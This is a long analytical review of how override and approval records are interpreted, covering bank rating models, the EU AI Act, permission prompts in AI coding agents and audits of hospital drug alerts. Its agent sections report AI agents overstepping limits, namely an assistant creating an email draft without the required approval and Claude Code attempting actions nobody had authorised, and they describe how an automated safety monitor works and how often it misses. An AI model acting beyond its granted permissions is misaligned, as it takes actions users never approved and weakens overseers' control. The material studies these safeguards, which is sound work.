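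Under the draft standards, a bank may be able to correct a model sooner when a review of overrides shows that it needs a small change. The Council of the EU (2026) describes a system in which banks generally notify supervisors of routine updates instead of waiting for approval, unless the changes exceed set limits. The standards also cover changes to the override process itself, which iason's *EBA Streamlines supervisory approvals for IRB model changes* (2026) includes in its list of model changes.

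#### US guidance after April 2026

The United States has moved the other way. Its 2011 guidance on model risk, as posted by the federal deposit insurer, the FDIC (2024), advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they performed. The guidance said a model may need revision if the override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve the model's performance. It also warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, so a bank that waits for complaints will hear less about errors in its favour.

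On 17 April 2026 US regulators replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which doesn't mention overrides. It still advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and to use feedback from users, and a bank could include overrides in that work. The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes simple rule-based software, generative AI and AI agents.

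The same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its older advice on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). In that advice, the OCC (1997) warned that excessive overrides can undermine a scoring model. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on model risk, including banks' use of AI, so the guidance may change again. In a manual, the FDIC (2024) told its examiners to expect bank managers to review reports on how overrides perform.

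### Triggers, deadlines and expiry dates

| | Google's Tricorder | Process plants | EU banks with their own rating models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Not useful" clicks reach 10% of the clicks counted | An operator shelves an alarm, or a technician needs to bypass a safety function | Someone overrides a rating, or the override rate exceeds the bank's limit |
| Deadline | No fixed date | The end of the shelving period or of the approved bypass | No fixed date for analysing performance; business ratings need a yearly review |
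| Owner | The analyser's author | The operator for shelving, and whoever authorised the bypass | The person who approved the override, and the bank for the analysis |
| Penalty | Google can switch off the analyser | The alarm returns; regulators can penalise uncontrolled changes | Supervisors can demand more capital or withdraw permission to use the model |

Only the plants' time limits work when everyone forgets about the exception. A shelved alarm comes back by itself, so anyone who wants the exception to continue has to ask for it again. The other limits depend on someone acting. With Tricorder, the analyser's author has to repair it or someone at Google has to switch it off, and at a bank, analysts have to study the overridden loans.

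Article 173 of the same EU regulation requires banks to review business ratings every year, which works almost like an expiry date for overrides. The bank must change a rating that the review no longer supports, and someone who doesn't benefit directly from the lending decision must carry out or approve the review. An override can last for years, but only if reviewers find it justified each year.

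An expiry date doesn't guarantee a real review, because people can renew an exception as thoughtlessly as they dismiss a warning. If operators shelve an alarm for eight hours and renew it at every shift change, 90 consecutive exceptions will keep it silent for 30 days. A plant can catch this by counting renewals and having an engineer review the alarm after, say, the third one.

How long an exception should last depends on why someone made it. An exception for a broken sensor should end when the repair is due. One for a surgical ward's drug-switching protocol could last until the hospital next revises it. The alerts that Leuven's pharmacists muted came back after 14 days, whereas some AI coding agents let users grant a permission with no end date.

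Expiry works best when restoring the original rule is the safe option. If the original rule is faulty, restoring it brings back the fault. A hospital that silenced flu-shot reminders in its operating theatres wouldn't want them to reappear during surgery because a committee hadn't met to renew the exception. It could instead set a review date and hold a named person accountable if the review doesn't happen.

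### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act protects people's ability to override systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores consumers' credit. But it has no equivalent of Article 172(3).

Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that the people who oversee it can disregard, override or reverse its output, decide not to use it in a particular situation, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

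Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The Act requires these logs to record events that help with monitoring and identifying risks, but generally not overrides.

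Article 72 comes closest to requiring an analysis. Providers must actively collect, document and analyse relevant data about a system's performance throughout its life. Override data could well be relevant, and a provider that had it would find it hard to justify ignoring a clear pattern. But the article doesn't mention overrides, and the data may come from deployers who never counted them.

Suppose an employer uses a high-risk system to screen job applications, and recruiters reverse 70% of its rejections of people who took time off to raise children. The provider has built a working override button, and the employer has trained its recruiters and kept the logs. The provider and the employer could both meet the explicit requirements on overrides without anyone calculating that rate. Under a rule like Article 172(3), the employer would have to record each reversal and find out how the people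 it hired as a result performed in the job.

Banks may face both sets of rules. If a bank uses high-risk AI to score consumers, Article 26 treats its monitoring duty as fulfilled when it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law. Article 172(3) would require the bank to analyze overrides only if the score also feeds into the internal ratings used to calculate its capital requirements.

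The Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, including recruitment and consumer credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

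## The view that routine approvals say little: permission prompts in AI agents

A bank that checks how its overridden loans performed can usually assume that someone thought about each override. People who regard overrides as a habit doubt that users think about each click when they make dozens a day. Some of the most direct evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that write software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer.

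Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent proposes to install a software package. The program pauses, displays the command and waits for an answer. The developer usually has three choices:

- Allow once. The agent runs the command and will ask again next time.
- Allow always. The agent runs the command and stops asking about commands of that kind.
- Deny. The agent doesn't run the command, and often looks for another way to do the job.

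For permission prompts, the rule is "stop and ask". An agent that stops and gets a one-time approval has followed the rule, so a high approval rate doesn't mean that people are rejecting it, as frequent dismissals of an alert by doctors might. A permanent "allow" is a standing exception to the rule. As with doctors' clicks, the log of one-time approvals doesn't show whether anyone read the prompt before answering.

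The log may not even show that a person answered. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it still created an email draft without asking them. Counting every completed action under that setting as a user's approval would therefore include actions that no user approved.

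### Anthropic's case for fewer prompts

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a growing share of users had also written permanent allow-rules. The company concluded that many people were approving prompts by reflex. It responded with auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with an automated check.

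A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself. If 3 in every 100 proposed commands are bad, a developer who judges every command correctly will approve 97% of them, and so will a developer who denies 3 in 100 at random. The rise from 93% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved. Auto mode became available between the two measurements, so they may describe different groups of users.

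Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, so they evidently push back when a question seems worth their time. But a developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, and she rarely has a reason to refuse a command that runs the tests.

To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the automated check's decisions on the same commands.

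The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the company had required approval from both the tester and the check, it would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. So they were a poor backup for the check, although six catches are too few to say much about the difference between the two rates.

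Testers also got worse during the sessions, as the habit view predicts. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. But even early on they approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue within a session can't be the main explanation. They may have already had the habit, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared much what happened to the code.

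### Limits of the comparison

The testers had little reason to care, because they worked in an environment built for the study and not on their own projects. A developer whose own customer database is at risk may read the prompts more closely. The company that ran the comparison also sells the agent and benefits when customers let it work for hours without interruption.

Testing a check only on dangerous commands can also make it look better than it is, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's March tests include harmless actions too, so they show the tradeoff between allowing dangerous actions and blocking harmless ones.

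In the design Anthropic described in March, auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions go to a second AI model, which receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic leaves these out so that they can't persuade the second model to allow a bad action. The second model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews the action again with more reasoning.

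| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions allowed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step reduces false alarms from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but it also makes the check miss more of the actions it should catch. In the 52 cases, Claude Code had tried to do something that Anthropic's employees hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The August study's miss rate was 11%, but its commands were written to be clearly dangerous, while the real cases often looked like reasonable attempts to solve the user's problem.

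In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Automated checks, like analysts, can therefore infer more from an approval than it supports.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The tester study is consistent with this advice, because it compares the check with the review people gave in practice, which was far from careful.

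Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. If developers followed Anthropic's advice and kept manual approval for production systems, the manual sessions had more opportunities for serious harm.

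### The change of default

When auto mode launched, Claude Code still asked by default before each file write and shell command, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported. The defaults have since changed in several steps:

- From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise.
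- On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get notice before it became the default for their organisations.
- From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, auto mode is the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, whatever the plan, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a documentation page. The page gives no date for this change, but Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, a blog post of 23 November, describes it as already in effect.

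Other companies may not have done the same. Michael and Roesner found that the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was off by default in mid-2026.

With fewer prompts, Anthropic will have fewer human approvals to study, and a growing share of them will come from people who chose to keep the prompts. The actions that the check blocks may become a more useful record, because each block gives a reviewer a specific decision to examine, while a long run of approvals mostly records actions that nobody questioned. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained at least one block.

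### What developers say about their own approvals

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study from October, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. These groups can overlap. A third said they had become less careful over time.

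The interviews suggest several reasons for quick approvals. One developer stopped paying attention because the agent kept asking for similar things. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, didn't intend to read anything. Others relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can damage. They had a sensible reason to skim, but their approvals would be a poor guide to what they'd allow outside the sandbox.

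Salerno and colleagues therefore warn makers of adaptive permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. A developer who approves 40 network requests during a rushed afternoon hasn't necessarily decided that the agent may always use the network.

The survey also counts against the strongest form of the habit view, in which approvals carry no information. About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, an approval of an unusual deletion carries more information than the twentieth approval of a test run, and an analyst shouldn't give the two equal weight.

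These are self-reports from volunteers, who may overstate how carefully they read. Nearly half claimed to read requests carefully, yet Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven. Both results could be accurate if developers take more care with their own code, or if people read a command and still fail to see what it would do. A study that planted harmless but alarming-looking commands in developers' real projects, with their consent, could help distinguish these explanations.

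Denials can be ambiguous too. A developer who denies a request to read a password file may object to that one action, or to any solution that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say which they mean. Otherwise, a system that learns from the denial may avoid the file but keep proposing solutions the developer doesn't want.

### Rules that users write in advance

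If people approve too much when an agent interrupts them, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks that the participant had assigned, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Yan calls these seven *overreach*. There were three groups:

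- In the first, 34 people approved or denied every action.
- In the second, 44 people decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The model approved the other eight itself.
- In the third, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The assistant then followed their rules, and five actions that fit no category ran automatically.

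The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve each action and 54% in the group with the AI reviewer. After adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20 percentage points less than the approval group, with a margin of error of 12 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

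The rules did little because most of them only required the assistant to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant carried out 148 of the 245 overreach actions that the 35 participants faced. Only 15 of those ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

When the assistant asked about overreach, participants with rules said yes 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Part of this difference arises because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the count excluded the most reluctant people. That can't explain the whole difference, because participants with rules still allowed about 60% of all overreach when their automatic blocks are included. Yan's experiment can't show why they approved more.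 They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the serious risks.

An action that overreaches can still be wanted. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of it. Comparing approvals with what people said before the simulation began gives better evidence that approvals are unreliable. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never take a particular action but had later chosen an "ask" rule that covered it. When prompted, participants approved 24 of the 56.

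These results support the habit view less than they seem to. The people who were asked to approve each action denied 60% of the overreach, far better than Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. These people made only 18 decisions, which were worded in plain language and concerned matters such as bank records and spending. People may be able to judge a short series of requests that they understand. If so, a high approval rate elsewhere could partly reflect too many prompts or prompts written in technical language.

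The experiment took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data, so it can't show how people's rules would develop over months. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment ended, though the gap was similar without them. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, the AI reviewer in the second group referred doubtful actions to the participant and never blocked them itself.

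Yan suggests that a system could detect repeated decisions and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, for instance, the system might offer to allow messages to that colleague only. Confirmation matters because the user's earlier approvals didn't cover future actions.

### Predicting permissions from past choices

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about past choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, they argue that agents need too many pieces of personal data for users to approve each one, so a permission assistant should learn what a user tends to allow and decide for them.

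Researchers recruited 205 people online and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. For each request, such as one to share a passport number with a travel-booking tool, participants could choose to share always, share once, refuse once or never share. The study covered only data sharing, so it doesn't show whether anyone could predict approvals of a coding agent's commands.

The researchers' system gives a language model the user's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitudes to privacy. It adds predictions based on people who made similar choices, a technique called *collaborative filtering* that film services use for recommendations. If Ana and Ben have agreed on most requests so far, Ben's refusal to share his tax records suggests that Ana will refuse too.

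The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When it made only the predictions it was most confident in, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered 26% of the requests, and the user would have to decide the rest. Accuracy rose from 66.9% with no past decisions to 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier queries.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a program that always shares data. Participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so that program would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the system without any history. But it would also have shared everything that people wanted to keep private, while the researchers' system wrongly shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the participant had refused, or roughly 350 of 2,319.

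The system's success doesn't settle the dispute with Salerno and colleagues, because the two studies concern different kinds of choice. Wu and colleagues trained and tested their system only on "always" and "never" answers, and left out one-time decisions. They also asked participants about privacy first, to make them think about it. Their results therefore support learning from choices that people meant to last, but don't show that a system can learn what a tired developer wants from hundreds of one-time approvals.

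Even deliberate choices can be a poor basis for automating permissions. Participants often shared more data than a task required, and when they mistakenly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would share the unnecessary data too.

A user therefore needs a way to correct what the system has learned. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later. Two others updated their policies based on users' decisions during a task and gave users no way to prevent or reverse the update. In such a system, one hurried click could become a standing exception even if the user never chose "always".

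## What an override rate shows, and what an audit adds

Anyone acting on overrides first needs to know how to interpret the records. Most organisations start with the override rate because it is easy to calculate, but opposite faults can produce the same rate.

Suppose two alerts each appear 1,000 times a year, and users override each of them 900 times. The alerts differ in precision.

| | Alert A | Alert B |
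|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10% | 60% |
| Correct warnings | 100 | 600 |
| Correct warnings that users dismiss | 0 | 500 |
| False warnings that users dismiss | 900 | 400 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |

Alert A is wrong nine times in ten and its users make no mistakes in responding to it, so the hospital should narrow the alert. Alert B is right more than half the time, but its users dismiss 500 of its 600 correct warnings along with all 400 false ones. Narrowing Alert B could remove the false alarms, but the dismissed correct warnings are the bigger problem.

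If *p* is the precision, *m* the share of correct warnings that users dismiss and *d* the share of false warnings that they dismiss, then

$$\text{override rate} = p\,m + (1-p)\,d$$

The log gives only the override rate. Even if users dismiss every false warning, a 90% override rate is consistent with any precision from 10% to 100%. A 5% rate is no easier to interpret, since the rule could be excellent or users could be accepting its warnings without checking them.

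### Auditing a sample

An audit can supply the missing numbers. Experts read the patients' notes for a sample of overrides and decide which were appropriate.

The hospital with 900 overrides of its alert for two blood thinners picks 100 of them at random, and a pharmacist and a doctor judge that 20 were wrong. That suggests about 180 wrong overrides in the year. Another sample of 100 would have given a somewhat different answer, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 120 to 260. Even with this wide range, the audit separates this alert from the other two, since an audit would have found no wrong overrides for Alert A and about 56 in 100 for Alert B.

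The hospital also needs to check the 100 alerts that doctors followed, because some of those may have been false too. If 80 were correct, and an override was wrong exactly when the warning was correct, there were 180 + 80 = 260 correct warnings. The alert's precision is then 26%, and doctors heeded 80 of the 260 correct warnings, or 31%, so the hospital has a problem with both the alert and doctors' responses to it.

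A doctor can be right to override a correct drug-interaction warning, for example when the patient needs both drugs and someone is monitoring the risk. Reviewers should therefore record separately whether the warning was correct and whether the doctor responded correctly.

Auditing 400 overrides instead of 100 would narrow the interval to roughly 155 to 205 wrong overrides a year, if the share of wrong ones stayed at 20%. The extra work is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. If 120 wrong overrides a year would already justify a repair, the hospital doesn't need to audit more than 100.

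### When a warning is worth showing

The audit doesn't tell the hospital whether a precision of 26% is good enough, because that depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* now be the chance that a warning is correct in a particular case, *c* the cost of a needless interruption, and *L* the loss from a missed warning. Showing the warning wastes *c* with probability 1 − *p*. Keeping quiet loses *L* with probability *p*. Showing it is therefore better when

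$$pL > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

If a missed warning is nine times as bad as a needless interruption, then *c* = 1, *L* = 9, and the threshold is 1/10. A warning with a 26% chance of being correct is well above it. Alert A, at 10%, is exactly at the threshold, because its 900 false alarms do 900 units of harm and catching 100 problems prevents 900.

An average like this can hide a useful part of the alert. Suppose 200 of Alert A's warnings concern patients with weak kidneys and are right 40% of the time, while the other 800 are right 2.5% of the time. If the hospital stops showing the 800, it avoids 780 needless interruptions but loses 20 correct warnings. Counting each lost warning as nine needless interruptions, the loss equals 180 interruptions, so the net benefit equals 600. The override rate falls from 90% to 60%.

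The formula assumes that people act on correct warnings. If they act on only a share *h* of them, showing a correct warning saves *hL* on average, and the threshold becomes *c*/(*c* + *hL*). An alert that nobody acts on isn't worth showing at any level of precision. Alert B's users act on one correct warning in six, which raises its threshold from 10% to 40%.

Few hospitals could measure *c* and *L* exactly, but a committee can calculate what ratio between them would justify a warning. Only about 1.1% of the blood-thinner overrides reviewed in Leuven involved a real overlap. If missing a real case is at least 90 times as bad as a needless interruption, warnings with that precision are worth sending to someone who will act on them. A ratio that high seems plausible given the risk of bleeding, particularly if the warning goes to a pharmacist's worklist instead of interrupting a doctor.

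Interruptions also vary in how much harm they do. The fiftieth pop-up of the day may do more harm than the first if it makes people read the next one less carefully, and a line of text beside the order does less than either.

### How often real overrides were appropriate

Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, but this share differed greatly between types of alert. The table compares these results with those of the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

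| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides, Nanji and colleagues | Appropriate overrides, systematic review |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% | 82%–98% |
| Drug allergy | 96.5% | 63.4%–100% |
| Substitute from the hospital's approved drug list | 82.5% | 57%–82.8% |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 0%–95% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% | 14.3%–57% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% | 27%–87.5% |

The duplicate-drug alerts look like Alert A, and Nanji and colleagues suggest refining them, along with the allergy and substitution alerts. The kidney alerts look more like Alert B, because clinicians were almost always wrong to dismiss them. A hospital that switched off the alerts with the highest override rates could easily remove the wrong ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary from the US government's patient-safety site, cautions that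 the hospital studied used an older system built in-house, so the results may not apply to more common software.

The review's ranges are only a rough guide. The text gives a range of up to 95% for appropriate interaction overrides, but the highest figure for them in the table is 84%. The table also includes a study that found only 12% of kidney overrides appropriate, well below the range in the text.

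Results for kidney alerts were almost the reverse at another time and with other software. Shah, Amato and colleagues studied two kinds of these alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston after it had moved to a commercial system. EHRIntelligence reports that clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended a different dose and all 5,095 that recommended avoiding a drug. Reviewers judged 90.5% of the dose overrides and 76.5% of the avoidance overrides appropriate. Only 12.5% of the dose alerts and 29.6% of the avoidance alerts had appeared appropriately. A hospital therefore can't assume that another hospital's figures for kidney alerts apply to its own.

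If the samples were typical, about 4,700 of those overrides in a year were still wrong. Clinicians also appear to have rejected every one of more than 42,000 alerts, so someone should check whether the software could record an acceptance at all.

### How reviewers decide

Much of the variation between studies may come from the reviewers' criteria. Two studies in the systematic review examined drug-interaction alerts shown to outpatient prescribers from 2009 through 2011, and their research teams shared several members. One found that 12% of the overrides were appropriate. The other, by Slight and colleagues, found 68.2%, even though it sampled the clinicians who overrode most often.

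Slight and colleagues began by screening drug pairs, not individual patients. They counted an override as inappropriate if the pair raised the risk of certain harms, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. This makes judgements consistent, but an override would still count as inappropriate even if the doctor had a good reason to prescribe the pair.

They then used written criteria to check the charts for the 338 overrides that had passed. A doctor who promised to monitor a patient on methotrexate, for example, had to order the test within three days, while a doctor monitoring digoxin had two weeks. The doctors had done what their stated reason implied in 214 cases. If an override counts as appropriate only when the doctor followed through, the appropriate share of the original 496 overrides falls from 68% to 43%.

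For *Development of an algorithm to assess appropriateness of overriding alerts*, Her, Seger and colleagues (2016) took a random sample of 5,000 overrides in which prescribers had requested a drug outside the hospital's approved list. A pharmacist and a physician sorted the prescribers' stated reasons into categories, and the team used the results to design a procedure for judging overrides. Criteria built this way cover the situations that prescribers describe, but they depend on those descriptions being accurate.

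Researchers usually have two people judge the same cases and report their agreement as *kappa*, a score on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low even when two people mostly agree. If each reviewer calls 90% of overrides appropriate, they will agree on 82% of cases by chance alone. Agreement on 88% then gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

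The systematic review reports kappas between 0.79 and 0.97 and calls them excellent. But pairs of reviewers agreed closely both in the study that found 12% of interaction overrides appropriate (kappa 0.89) and in the one that found 68.2% appropriate (kappa 0.84). A high kappa means that two people can apply the criteria in the same way, which is useful, but the criteria may still be wrong. Reviewers also can't fully check their verdicts against what happened to patients, because of selective outcomes.

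An audit's sample can also distort its result. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors overrode 4.2 million alerts in two and a half years. Two clinical pharmacists audited 307 of these overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate. The sample included nearly equal numbers of most types of alert, although duplicate-drug alerts made up about 79% of all overrides and drug-allergy alerts well under 1%. Weighting each type by its share of all overrides raises the proportion judged appropriate to about 87%.

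That corrected figure rests mostly on 37 duplicate-drug alerts, 32 of which were overridden appropriately. With so few cases, the number of wrong overrides of duplicate-drug alerts could be anywhere from about 200,000 to 940,000. An earlier pilot at the same hospitals found that only 59% of overrides were appropriate in a random sample of 92 alerts. The pharmacists were still working out their criteria during the pilot, which may explain part of the gap.

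### Overrides that the log records as acceptances

An audit can also correct the override rate itself. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed 382 medication alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The log recorded 200 as overridden and 182 as followed. But the medical records showed that many doctors had removed the order when the alert appeared, then entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. By the researchers' count, doctors had overridden 355 alerts, including at least 155 of the 182 that the log recorded as followed.

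An earlier study at the hospital, based only on logs, found an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% in this sample. The difference isn't all due to re-entered orders, because Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had also changed the database behind its alerts.

Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. The share was about the same for alerts the log showed as overridden (7%) and those it showed as followed (7.7%). A model trained on those log entries would therefore have learned very little about which alerts were relevant.

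The corrected counts give values for the three unknowns in the override-rate formula. Precision was 7.3%, and doctors dismissed 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%) and 340 of the 354 irrelevant ones (96%). Most of the overrides therefore happened because the alerts were irrelevant, as with Alert A, but doctors also dismissed more than half of the relevant ones.

These alerts appeared as text beside the order and required no response, so a false one was less of a burden than a false pop-up would have been. But doctors followed only 13 relevant alerts while receiving 354 irrelevant ones. The alerts were worthwhile only if preventing one error justified at least 27 needless messages.

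These estimates depend on difficult judgements. Before discussing a case, the three reviewers often disagreed about whether an alert was relevant (kappa 0.47) and whether the doctor responded well (kappa 0.28). The software didn't ask doctors for reasons, so the reviewers also had to work out from the chart why a doctor had gone ahead despite an alert.

### Reasons from a menu

Asking for a reason doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In the two Riyadh hospitals, doctors had to choose a reason from a menu whenever they overrode an alert. For 37.7% of overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected", and for another 43.4% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. About four in five overrides therefore had no recorded explanation.

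Doctors typed 13,461 comments, but 68% were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". That left about one meaningful comment for every 1,000 overrides. The number of alerts probably contributed, since the software showed more than three for every medicine ordered for an inpatient.

The menu was part of the problem. Its other main options recorded that a doctor or pharmacist had reviewed the alert, consulted someone or used clinical judgement, but not what was wrong with the alert or unusual about the patient. Alsaidan and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants a patient to take 9 mg of warfarin. The doctor may have to order several tablet strengths to make up the dose, and the software can treat them as duplicates. A reviewer could not identify that fault from "Physician approved override", but could from an option such as "tablets combine to make one dose".

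Doctors give different reasons for overrides when the menu offers different options. At the Medina hospital that Alanazi and colleagues studied, doctors chose "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for 27.1%. Those were also the two most common choices in the Boston practices, which offered the same options. Differences between two hospitals' recorded reasons may mostly reflect differences in their menus.

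Some override reasons are more reliable than others. Among the overrides that passed Slight and colleagues' first screening, doctors kept about a third of their promises to monitor the patient and 60% of their promises to adjust the dose. When doctors selected "patient has already tolerated combination", enough time had passed to support this in 80.8% of cases. The researchers defined enough time as five half-lives of the newer drug (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a dose).

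In this sample, "already tolerated" proved true more often than promises such as "will monitor" were kept. An analyst could reasonably give it more weight, and could use prescription dates to check some of the claims automatically. Menus like these would also make it harder to sort overrides into Singh and colleagues' five types.

### Broken alerts and angry comments

Free-text comments can still be very useful for finding faults. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, studied alerts at Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group. Of 282 rules that had triggered an alert at least once in nearly two years, 120 had received ten or more comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments on each of the 120 and checked the complaints against patients' charts and the rules' logic. Sixty-two of the rules were broken, meaning that the alert had appeared at least once when it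 shouldn't have under the rule's own logic. Another 13 worked as written but didn't account for something important in the chart.

One broken alert was for patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. It was supposed to appear if a patient's potassium was below 3.0 or if nobody had measured it in the past 90 days. Doctors complained that it appeared for patients with normal results. The researchers found that it appeared whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a spoiled blood sample. After a repair, the number of alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

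Reading every comment takes time, so the researchers tested ways to decide which rules to examine first. They first ranked rules by how often their alerts drew comments. Only 8 of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected from a random choice. They then compiled a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested annoyance, and ranked rules by the share of comments that matched. Of the top 20 in this ranking, 16 had a fault. A statistical classifier trained on comments that a researcher had labelled by hand found 17, a gain that hardly justified the extra work.

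The gain over random choice is modest, mainly because most of the 120 rules were faulty anyway. A single misfire was enough to count a rule as broken, so the 62 rules weren't necessarily wrong most of the time. Aaron and colleagues didn't investigate rules with few comments, so they could have missed other faults.

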